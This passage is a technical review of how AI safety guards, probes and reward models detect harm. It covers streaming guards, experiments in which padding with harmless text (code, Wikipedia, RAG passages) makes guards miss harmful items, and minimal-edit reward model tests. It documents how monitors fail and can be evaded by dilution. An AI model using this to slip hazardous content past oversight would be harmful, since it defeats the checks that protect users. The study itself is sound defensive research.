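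### Guards that learn from labels on parts of an answer

Several newer guards use finer labels, including two mentioned earlier, HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard-Stream (the streaming version of the guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another, also called SentGuard, along with its dataset, StreamSafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard.

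| Guard or dataset | Unit that gets a label | Source of the label | Harm share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | Sentence, then word | Language model, then part-of-speech software | Yes, as averages |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Token | Guard model and a second language model | No |
| SentGuard (StreamSafe) | Answer up to the end of a sentence or clause | Annotation pipeline, with a subset inspected by the researchers | No |
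| StreamGuard | Answer up to a given token | Guard model | No |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Token | Language model judges, or the way the text was generated | No |

To find where the harm begins, the Qwen team cut off each unsafe answer after every token and had several language models continue it. They applied their own guard model to the completed answers. If it classified at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, a larger language model checked the cut-off text alone, because models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way. The first token at which both checks flag the text marks the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole answer.

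Such labels can't be converted into a harm share. In a 1,000-token answer with a hazardous fragment at tokens 301 to 320, the boundary method labels the last 700 tokens unsafe, or 70% of the answer, although only 2% of it is harmful. If the same fragment came at the end, the method would label 2% unsafe. This is reasonable for a streaming classifier, since an answer that has already given step Y remains unsafe whatever comes next. It may also help with small fragments, because the guard has to learn to keep labelling the answer unsafe through hundreds of harmless tokens.

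Yu and colleagues apply the same principle to sentences. StreamSafe contains about 62,000 complete and partial conversations, made from 8,900 complete ones. An answer, partial or complete, counts as unsafe if it includes the first unsafe sentence. The software also splits text at commas, so the "sentences" are often clauses, with an average length of about ten tokens. It makes no exception for decimal points, so it would split a number such as 2.5 in two.

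SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two pieces, averaged over five test sets. On StreamSafe, two pieces total roughly 20 tokens. Either the harm in most of these answers starts almost immediately, or the guard often flags them before it starts. The measure can't distinguish the two, because flagging an unsafe answer counts as fully correct even if nothing harmful has appeared yet.

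Kavumba and colleagues used a test set from the Qwen team that marks the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe answers. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers. A flag counts as on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. A guard that caught every answer with an unsafe first sentence and none of the others would still be on time for 91%. Only about 73 answers can be used to test whether a guard notices harm that begins later, and the paper gives no separate result for them.

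StreamGuard's own training labels describe what is likely to come next. For a partial answer, Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from four language models, had a Qwen guard model score each completed answer from 0 to 1, and took the average:

v = (o_1 + … + o_16) / 16.

Suppose only one continuation in 16 would contain a hazardous detail. Just before the detail appears, v is about 0.06, which is a fair forecast. Once it appears, all 16 completed answers contain it and v should jump to 1, but only if the guard model detects the detail in each of them. If the guard model misses small fragments, the text will be labelled safe and StreamGuard will learn to miss them too. The one safeguard is that Kavumba and colleagues use the original dataset's whole-output label for the final token. Qwen3Guard-Stream has the same weakness because its boundary also depends on a guard model's verdicts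 on completed answers.

Lenin and colleagues avoid some of this dependence in HaloGuard 2.0. For their first training set, a language model quoted the earliest passage that made each answer unsafe, and they located the quotation in the text. They left out answers on which two language-model judges disagreed. For the second set, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, which gave them the exact boundary in 27,280 answers. The harm starts later in these answers, but it may be a single sentence or most of the text, and the paper doesn't report its length.

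Lenin and colleagues also found that better detection of late harm can lower a guard's benchmark score. In an earlier round of this work, they compared a guard trained further on the second set with an equal mixture of that guard and the original. The further-trained guard detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, while the mixture detected 47.6%. But the further-trained guard had a lower macro F1 on six standard test sets, at 76.3 against 81.0. A developer who chose by the standard tests would therefore pick the mixture, which misses more late harm. The released guard is also an equal mixture, and Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens detection partway through an answer.

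### What a dataset would have to record

SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition on finding toxic language, labelled individual characters in short online posts, so the data showed where each toxic passage began and ended. *From Judgment to Interference* points out that datasets like this consist mostly of texts under 200 words and depend on human annotators, which makes them hard to expand. Toxic language is also easier to mark than technical harm, since most readers recognise an insult but it may take a chemist to see which number in a procedure matters.

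A dataset that could show whether detectors give small fragments too little weight would need to mark where each hazardous passage starts and ends, and link passages that are harmful only in combination. A qualified person would also have to apply the removal test to each answer. Where annotators disagree, the dataset should keep the answer and record the disagreement, because filters like FineHarm's may remove the borderline cases that matter here. It should also record whether the prompt was harmless, to expose detectors that judge the prompt instead of the answer, as the first HaloGuard 2.0 model did.

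Researchers could then report false negative rates separately for answers with a harm share below 1%, from 1% to 5%, and so on. They would also need to report where in the answer the harm appears, because its share doesn't determine its position. Each group would have to be fairly large. If a detector misses none of 20 harmful answers, its actual false negative rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With no misses in 300 answers, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

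Publishing the dataset would be awkward because it would effectively list dangerous details. Yu and colleagues recommend restricted access or redaction for StreamSafe, but redaction here would remove the words the test depends on. An easier first step would be for the FineHarm researchers to publish the distribution of harmful sentences per answer, and to have someone read a sample of the 13,300 supposedly harmless answers that are missing from the final dataset.

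## Experiments that surround harmful text with harmless text

Few datasets contain answers in which only a small part is harmful, but researchers can make them by surrounding harmful text with harmless text. Since 2025, several groups have tried this insertion test on chat models, guard models and probes. Most of the detectors missed more harm as the amount of harmless text grew. A few hardly changed, and some detectors that did well on very long texts also raised many more false alarms.

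### What the test can isolate

A simpler design would keep a text at the same length and vary the proportion that is harmful, but this also changes the amount of harmful text. Suppose a detector has a 30% chance of noticing each harmful sentence, whatever surrounds it. It would flag a 20-sentence text 30% of the time if one sentence were harmful (a harm share of 5%), and 97% of the time if ten were (50%). The difference comes entirely from the number of harmful sentences, though it looks like an effect of dilution.

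Faeze Ghorbanpour and Alexander Fraser make a similar argument in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. A ratio depends on both the number of harmful sentences and the total number, so a change in the result could come from either. They therefore kept the harmful sentences constant and added only harmless ones.

Added text can still hurt detection in two ways. It reduces the harm share, and it makes the whole text longer, which may be a problem in itself for a model trained on short texts. The amount of harmful text, the total length and the harm share are tied together, because any two of them determine the third. An experiment that changes one can keep only one of the others constant:

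| Design | Amount of harmful text | Total length | Harm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the ratio | Changes | Constant | Changes |
| Insertion test | Constant | Changes | Changes |
| Repeat the harmful text | Changes | Changes | Constant |

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) combined the last two designs. One set of texts surrounded a harmful item with Wikipedia passages, and the other filled the same length with copies of a harmful item. If detection falls much more in the first set, length alone can't explain the larger drop. The second set isn't a perfect control, because each extra copy is another chance to notice the harm.

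### How far detection falls

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, three chat models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received numbered lists of short texts and had to name the harmful entries. The texts were randomly chosen tweets and Wikipedia comments of about 30 tokens each, some of them toxic, offensive or hateful. Most lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and the researchers ran 128 trials per setting, each with a different random selection of texts.

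The insertion test used lists of 20 to 200 posts, of which 10 to 100 were harmful. Adding harmless posts lowered recall, here the proportion of harmful posts that the model named, for all three models and all three kinds of harm. Precision fell too, but that is weaker evidence, because precision drops whenever harmless items become more common. Suppose a model catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly names 10% of harmless ones. Its precision is 89% with ten posts of each kind, but 30% with 10 harmful and 190 harmless posts, even though its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

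Even the fall in recall may have causes other than a failure to detect sparse harm. In long lists, the models named roughly the right number of posts but often the wrong ones. If a model names ten posts when ten are harmful, each harmless post it names by mistake leaves a harmful one out, and a longer list gives more chances for such mistakes. The models flagged posts much more readily when they judged them one at a time. Llama 3 then called 71% of the posts in the hate speech set hateful, although only 38% were, and caught 89% of the hateful ones. So part of the recall it lost in long lists may come from flagging a smaller share of posts. The task is also harder than that of a guard, which needs to detect only one harmful post to block the text.

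When Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead varied the share of harmful text from 5% to 50%, recall rose throughout. Macro F1 stopped improving at about 25%, and sometimes declined after that, because the models began to mislabel more harmless posts. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models were generally best at finding harmful posts near the beginning and worst near the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets.

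They also found explicit abuse easier to detect than implied abuse, even without surrounding text. When Qwen 2.5 judged single posts, it caught 89% of explicit hate speech but only 69% of the implied kind. A hazardous technical detail may well be closer to the implied kind, because its wording doesn't have to sound dangerous.

Chen and colleagues tested guard models on harmful and harmless items from 17 safety benchmarks, which they embedded in Wikipedia text for a total length of between about 250 and 32,000 words. Averaged over 13 guards, the proportion of harmful items caught fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The individual guards differed greatly, as these five show:

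| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

As the text grew from 250 to 4,000 words, the first three guards lost 2 to 8 percentage points, while Llama Guard 3 lost 40. A 4,000-word answer is long for a chatbot, so dilution looks avoidable in ordinary answers. At 32,000 words, even the Qwen guard missed two-thirds of the harmful items, although its developers' policy calls for an unsafe verdict on any text with prohibited content. WildGuard's last figure partly reflects a technical failure, because about 40% of its outputs at that length were unreadable and the researchers counted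 those as wrong.

Texts filled with copies of a harmful item were easier to catch. The average proportion caught fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points for items in Wikipedia text. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and length a smaller one. That seems right, but the 18 points probably understate the effect of length because the texts contain extra copies of the harmful item.

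They also measured *attention* in six guards, meaning the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. At the token where the guard produces its verdict, attention on the harmful item fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text became 128 times longer. Under a plain average, the weight of an item of constant size would have fallen by a factor of 128. These guards therefore give a harmful fragment more weight than its share of the text but less than its share of the harm, and dilution still changes their verdicts.

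Hiding everything except the harmful item raised the proportion caught from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead kept an equal amount of the surrounding text, the figure fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text doesn't help by itself. Since the guards called nearly a quarter of these texts unsafe even without the harmful item, some of their correct verdicts may have had little to do with it.

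These results suggest splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one. Chen and colleagues report that a version of this improved the average result of the six guards by 22% across five benchmarks. But if an operator flags a text whenever any piece looks harmful, each added piece is another chance for a false alarm, as with the maximum of many token scores. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless 250-word pieces, independently of one another, it flags 72% of harmless texts with 128 pieces. Checking pieces separately also misses details that are harmful only in combination if they end up in different pieces.

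### A harmful request in a million tokens of code

The effect becomes extreme when a user gives a chatbot entire software projects to read. Kramár and colleagues built such prompts by placing a harmful request about cyberattacks before or after a huge amount of code, or just before its last part. They made harmless prompts in much the same way. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt has a harm share of about 0.01%.

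Except where the table notes otherwise, the probes learned only from shorter prompts. The researchers also chose the thresholds on short prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
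| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Selected rolling probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The mean probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones, as expected from averaging. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts alone, but only 1.3% when also trained on long ones. Its formula could therefore work on long attacks, but the probe hadn't learned large enough differences in weight from short prompts. The extra training cost 22 times the usual amount.

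In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. They write that the probe suffers from "overtriggering" on long texts, but that would produce too many false alarms. Dilution, which they also mention, fits the results much better. The threshold may have contributed, since a level that suits short prompts can be too high for long ones. Because the probe raised no false alarms, they had room to lower the threshold.

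The MultiMax probe, which takes the highest token scores, missed almost no long attacks but flagged nearly 8% of the long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The selected rolling probe, which takes the best short stretch of text, kept both error rates low, at about 3% and 1%. It was trained without any long prompts, so a better pooling rule can replace much of the training on long prompts.

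Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier, missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. Padding probably didn't help it, but the long attacks came from a different set of requests, which may have been a little easier. A strict insertion test would use the same harmful text at every length. Still, different requests can't plausibly explain a rise from 14% to 99% when other detectors did well on the same prompts. Flash Lite, a cheaper model in the same family, missed more than half of the long attacks, so using a language model as the detector doesn't guarantee good results. Kramár and colleagues caution that many of their estimates have large error bars, and the order of the best few detectors is uncertain.

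### When one harmless document is enough

Harmless text can also change a verdict without making the harmful part sparser. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's question, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added documents change guards' verdicts. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard, plus GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two of OpenAI's open models, instructed to act as guards.

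The researchers collected 54,179 answers from eight language models to 6,795 harmful questions. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question plus five related Wikipedia passages. Although the answer and the share of it that was harmful stayed the same, the guards changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases on average. Rates for individual guards ranged from about 5% to 15%.

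She and her colleagues inspected 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong and the rest from wrong to correct. If the sample is typical, the net loss of accuracy is only two or three percentage points. In a larger sample of 200, which included answers to harmless questions, 46.5% of the changes went from safe to unsafe. Dilution should push verdicts towards safe, so it can't be the whole explanation. Some borderline answers would probably get a different verdict after any change to the prompt.

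The number of passages made little difference. GPT-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when given one passage and 15.5% when given eight, and the increases for the other guards were between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points. She et al. conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. Random passages led to fewer changes than related ones in four of the five guards, so content had some effect. Telling the guards to ignore the passages slightly reduced the changes in all five.

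The same guards also judged the questions without answers. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of their verdicts on harmful questions, and 72% of those changes were for the worse. On harmless questions that sound suspicious, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two-thirds of those changes were corrections. The passages seem to push input guards towards "safe" whether or not that is right. She et al. call this a "benign-context bias" and suggest that the guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. A lecture-like introduction might lower a hazardous fragment's score in the same way.

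This conflicts with *LongGuard* less than it seems to. The overall rate of changed verdicts can hide a trend because corrections and mistakes both count towards it. As the number of passages rose from one to ten, the share of Llama Guard 4's changes that were for the worse grew from 55% to 95% when it judged questions, and Llama Guard 3's grew from 50% to 75%. More text therefore hurt those two guards' accuracy more than the overall rate suggests. The ten passages also total only around 2,000 words, near the lower end of the range that Chen and colleagues covered.

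The two experiments also put the harmless text in different places. She and colleagues added it to the question, so an output guard could still identify where the answer began. Chen and colleagues put it around the harmful item, within the text that the guard evaluated. Their setup is closer to a long answer with a hazardous fragment, where the harmless text is part of the answer. A little harmless context can probably bias a guard immediately, and a lot of it probably also dilutes the evidence.

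### Alarming words in harmless text

Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as padding, after removing every passage that any of several guards flagged. This helps keep harmful text out of the padding, but it also leaves hardly anything that could set off a false alarm. A detector could do well on such a test by reacting to every alarming word.

He and colleagues tested that failing directly. They chose 64 terms associated with biological weapons and 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination, and a second removed any that a reasonable person might find suspicious, which left 448. Every probe they tried, and a language model they had trained as a classifier, was worse at separating harmful from harmless text on this set than on their other biology tests. For example, the streaming probe from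 Cunningham and colleagues wrongly flagged a prompt in which a novelist asks whether some invented disease names sound too much like real ones.

Their own probe, which looks for agreement between several windows, classified the novelist's question correctly. In their main tests, at a 1% false positive rate, it improved the true positive rate (the proportion of harmful exchanges caught) by 35.55% relative to earlier streaming probes. The improvement was much smaller on the 448 prompts, where its AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one) was 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points higher than the Cunningham probe's on two underlying models. The new probe still flagged players who wanted help with a computer game about spreading a disease.

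He and colleagues also found that averaging the eight highest-scoring windows worked better than averaging four, but results got worse with 16. They attribute the decline to weak or irrelevant windows diluting the evidence. They don't report results by the length of the harmful part, so the best number of windows for very short fragments is unknown.

He and colleagues trained a version of the rolling probe that Kramár and colleagues had selected in their work on million-token prompts, and compared it with their own probe. They scored both only on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On a set of biology conversations, using activations from Llama 3.1, the rolling probe scored 19.6 out of 100 and their own scored 68.3. On a second biology test, the scores were close, at 93.4 and 96.0. A probe that can find a harmful request among unrelated code may therefore do badly when harmful and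 harmless text share a vocabulary, as they would in most answers about chemistry or biology.

The 448 prompts have no counterparts with the alarming word replaced by an ordinary one, so the test can't show how many false alarms the alarming words caused. Adding those counterparts would make it a proper insertion test in reverse, because each pair of harmless prompts would differ only in that word.

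### From whole requests to single details

In most of these experiments, the inserted text is a complete request, insult or harmful answer, which a detector can recognise without the surrounding text. The dangerous sentence in the student's history of compound X may be unremarkable to anyone who isn't a chemist. A detector that misses an entire harmful request among harmless text would probably miss such a sentence too, but one that finds the request might still miss the sentence. Good results on these tests are therefore less informative than bad ones.

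Most of the evidence also concerns what users write. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser used posts from the internet. In the study by She and colleagues, guards judged answers, but the extra text was in the question. *LongGuard* comes closest to testing dilution in outputs. When the harmful item made up at least half of the text, the guards caught 83.5% of harmful answers and 73.7% of harmful prompts. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 33.6% and 31.7%. Outputs therefore seem no less prone to dilution than prompts, although the texts with the smallest harmful shares are also mostly the longest. The items come from ordinary safety benchmarks, where answers tend to be harmful from the beginning, and the guard also sees the user's question, which may reveal the harm.

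Developers have begun to test their own guards this way. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a benchmark that places malicious content at different depths in long harmless documents and conversations. Some of that content is sparse or scattered across several places, a case that tests with a single inserted request don't cover.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models by placing harmful phrases or factual errors at different positions in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Language models prompted to compare answers were sensitive to both the position of the error and the length of the answer. Reward models that output a number were much less sensitive to length. However, longer answers contained proportionally more inserted text, so the harmful share stayed constant, as in the design that repeats the harmful text. The result therefore shows that these reward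 models cope with length but leaves open whether they cope with dilution.

The padding, whether random posts, software or encyclopedia articles, is usually unrelated to the harm. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that a mixture without natural flow may be easier for a model than a coherent text. A harmful sentence stands out more in an article about lighthouses than in a chapter on related chemistry. *LongGuard* partly addresses this by using related Wikipedia passages in half of its texts, but even those passages don't form one continuous answer with the harmful item.

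A closer test could start with a harmless question about compound X and a short answer whose only hazardous part is step Y. A chemist would confirm that the answer is harmless without that step. Researchers would then lengthen the answer with accurate, harmless material on the same subject, and make a copy of every version with step Y removed. If a detector flags the short answer but passes the long one, it is affected by dilution or length. If it flags every version, including the copies without step Y, it is reacting to the subject. If it passes every version, it does not detect step Y even in the short answer, and changing only the surrounding text would not have revealed that.

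## Experiments that change a few words and ask reward models to notice

To find out whether a system reacts to a dangerous step, researchers have to change that step and nothing else. They have run this minimal-edit test mostly on reward models, using factual errors rather than hazards. Reward models did poorly in 2024 and do much better now, but the safety sections of two leading benchmarks compare refusals with full answers, which differ in nearly every word.

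### What a reward model can learn from a pair

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. If d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of the actual choice, and training minimizes the *pairwise loss*:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−d)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers' scores are equal and 0.02 when the chosen answer is ahead by 4. If d is the chosen answer's lead, the gradient that widens it has size 1 / (1 + e^d), which falls from 0.5 to 0.018 over the same range. Pairs in which the chosen answer already scores far ahead therefore change the model very little.

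Suppose for simplicity that a score is a sum of points for relevance, clarity and a correct quantity. If the chosen answer is better on all three, training raises the points for all three, because the pair doesn't show which one mattered. Many pairs differ in relevance but very few differ in this particular quantity, so the points for relevance grow quickly. Once those points give the chosen answer a much higher score than the rejected one, training barely changes the points for the quantity. If both answers get the quantity wrong, the pair contains no information about it.

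Reward models can learn to favor traits that don't deserve credit, such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Pairs that differ only in the quantity avoid this problem because training has no other difference to credit.

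### One wrong word

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on such pairs. Its example is a 24-word answer about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct version, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. A third version, with the same wrong word and seven words of filler about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, got 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer would have a 45.5% chance of being chosen over the longer wrong one.

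The full benchmark covers chat, maths, programming and safety. For the chat part, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then, when prompted, inserted errors into its own answers. After human annotators checked both versions, 129 questions remained. For each of 529 maths problems and 228 programming tasks, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right answer and one wrong one. The safety part has 441 prompts.

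Each answer comes in three styles, so every question yields nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown formatting** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in 2024, correctly ranked 89.0% of Easy, 74.7% of Normal and 46.6% of Hard comparisons. Guessing would get 50%. Some models with lower averages did better on Hard, and SOLAR reached 69.4%, though it got only 57.5% on Easy.

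These figures show two separate problems. Even with styles matched, the Skywork model scored the wrong answer higher a quarter of the time, so it often failed to detect the error or gave it too little weight. It did detect many errors, but the drop from 74.7% to 46.6% means that style often outweighed them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin between scores. The benchmark counts a score of 4.48 for the correct response and 4.47 for the one with the error as fully correct. A model trained on those rewards would lose 0.01 by making the error and could gain 0.19 by adding the filler.

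### What the safety pairs compare

Only the chat part inserts errors into otherwise equal answers, and those answers are closely matched only in the concise style, where right and wrong answers both average 40 tokens. In the detailed style, wrong answers average 406 tokens and right ones 351. The maths and programming pairs are separate attempts at the same task, so they may differ throughout.

The safety part is even further from a minimal-edit test. For 284 harmful requests, it pairs a refusal with a harmful answer from a model without safety training. For 157 requests that only sound harmful, it pairs a helpful answer with a needless refusal. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on this part and 69.5% on chat. The first few words usually reveal whether an answer is a refusal, so the higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean that reward models are especially good at noticing harm.

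*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tests six small reward models trained on harmlessness data. They ranked 92–100% of pairs correctly on Safety Refuse, a test set where the right answer is a refusal, but only 8–18% on Safety Response, where the right answer is a helpful reply. A high score on harmful requests can therefore come from rewarding refusals, regardless of what the harmful answer contains. For the student's question about compound X, a proper test would pair a helpful answer with the same answer plus step Y.

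*RewardBench 2* has the same limitation. Each of its 450 safety items compares one answer that correctly declines with three that comply, although its rubrics allow partial refusals where appropriate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of these items as doubtful. In one, the supposedly correct answer refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds. The mislabelled items are about whether to comply, so correcting them wouldn't make the benchmark more sensitive to small hazards.

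Its 475 factuality items come closer, since many of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors, but the four answers in an item can come from different models and may differ in more than the error. The benchmark's developers also found that reward models had more trouble detecting errors that models made without instruction than errors made on request. Tests with planted errors may well overstate how reliably reward models notice the errors models make on their own.

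In a privacy check reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers removed possible personal details from preference pairs, or replaced them with placeholders, and their reward models still ranked 99.46–100% of the pairs correctly. They take this as evidence that the models judge substance and don't rely on personal information. That is good when the details are irrelevant, but a hospital that wants patients' stories anonymized needs a reward model that reacts to them. The check didn't test for this. One way to do so is to delete the detail from one of two identical answers and see whether the reward model prefers the edited one.

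### How far scores have risen

The Skywork developers trained their newer reward models on 26 million pairs, which they selected using human checking and automatic filters. One experimental version also used pairs that the filters had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The table compares these models with the 2024 leader and with two reward models from Wang and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of RM-Bench comparisons that the model ranked correctly.

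| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
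| The same, with the swapped pairs (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The best Skywork models improved on both Normal and Hard, so they are better at identifying right answers, not just less biased toward elaborate ones. The developers removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. The curated pairs can't fully explain the gains either, because the version built on Qwen3-8B used the same data and scored much lower on Hard.

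Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affects results on RM-Bench, then gave more weight to pairs that should improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy fell by 14.0, while Normal barely changed. The retrained model was less biased towards style but no better at spotting a wrong answer in the same style as the right one. Normal is the more relevant column for hazardous fragments, because any severe error that reward models overlook when comparing two answers in the same style would count there.

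Some of the latest papers report lower scores than the 2025 models. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an RM-Bench average of 76.1% and a chat score of 73.1%. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% and 71.2% for a model called STEP-GRM. Both papers appeared in November 2026 and leave Skywork-Reward-V2 out of their comparisons. *Skill-RM*, from June 2026, includes it and reports 91.5% for its own best model against Skywork's 92.8%. Small differences in chat scores mean little, because with 129 questions, an accuracy near 70% in any one of the nine comparisons has a margin of error of about 8 points.

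The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 led the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). It averages 84.1%, and *Skill-RM* has since reported 85.0%. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which lists results for 188 systems, doesn't consider RewardBench 2 saturated. But the Skywork model scores 96.7% on the safety items, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in other subjects.

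A higher benchmark score for a reward model doesn't guarantee that models trained with it will perform better. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' RM-Bench scores and the performance of models trained with them, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but the 0.55 correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares training runs that used successive versions of one judge. The version most accurate on a fixed test wasn't the most useful for training.

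### Scores that move when the meaning doesn't

Superficial changes to an answer can also strongly affect a reward model's scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to answer pairs from the original RewardBench, including paraphrasing answers, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in code. These changes should not affect which answer is better, but accuracy fell for all kinds of reward model they tested. In the maths pairs, right and wrong answers happened to present their results in different formats, and swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

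Their remedy was to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores:

| Subject | Standard training, original pairs | Standard training, altered pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
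| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

After paraphrase training, the alterations reduced the reward model's accuracy by less in every subject. In safety, though, the drop was smaller only because the new model started with lower accuracy on the original pairs, and it was also less accurate than the old model on the altered pairs.

Stability is also not enough, since a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly stable. Paraphrase training could push a reward model too far in this direction. If an automatic paraphrase changes a critical quantity by mistake, training on it teaches the model to ignore the kind of difference that a minimal-edit test checks for. Developers would need to run both stability and minimal-edit tests on the same model, because improving the result of one could worsen the other. The safety pairs in reWordBench can't reveal this trade-off,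 because they come from RewardBench and again involve choosing between refusals and harmful answers.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

Another approach is to reward each part of an answer separately instead of giving the whole answer a single reward. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues gave a reward after each segment, such as a sentence, and used separate reward models for different faults, such as irrelevance and factual errors. A bad sentence then lowers the reward at the point where it occurs. They tested the method on toxic language and long answers to questions, not on rare, severe details. It can penalize a hazardous sentence only if a reward model recognizes the hazard.

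The researchers behind *From Judgment to Interference* went down to single tokens. They used the monitor they had trained on FineHarm, their dataset with harm labels on words, to annotate rejected answers for *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This method trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of r, the pairwise loss uses a score computed from the main model's own probabilities:

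score = γ × sum of log(p_t / q_t) over all tokens t.

Here p_t is the probability that the model in training gives to token t, q_t is the probability from a fixed reference model, and γ is a constant. Training lowers the score of the rejected answer, which reduces the probability of its tokens whether or not they are harmful. The researchers changed the rejected answer's score to

γ × sum of s_t × log(p_t / q_t),

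where s_t is the monitor's harm score for the token. If a rejected answer has 1,000 tokens and the monitor gives 20 of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, only those 20 become less likely.

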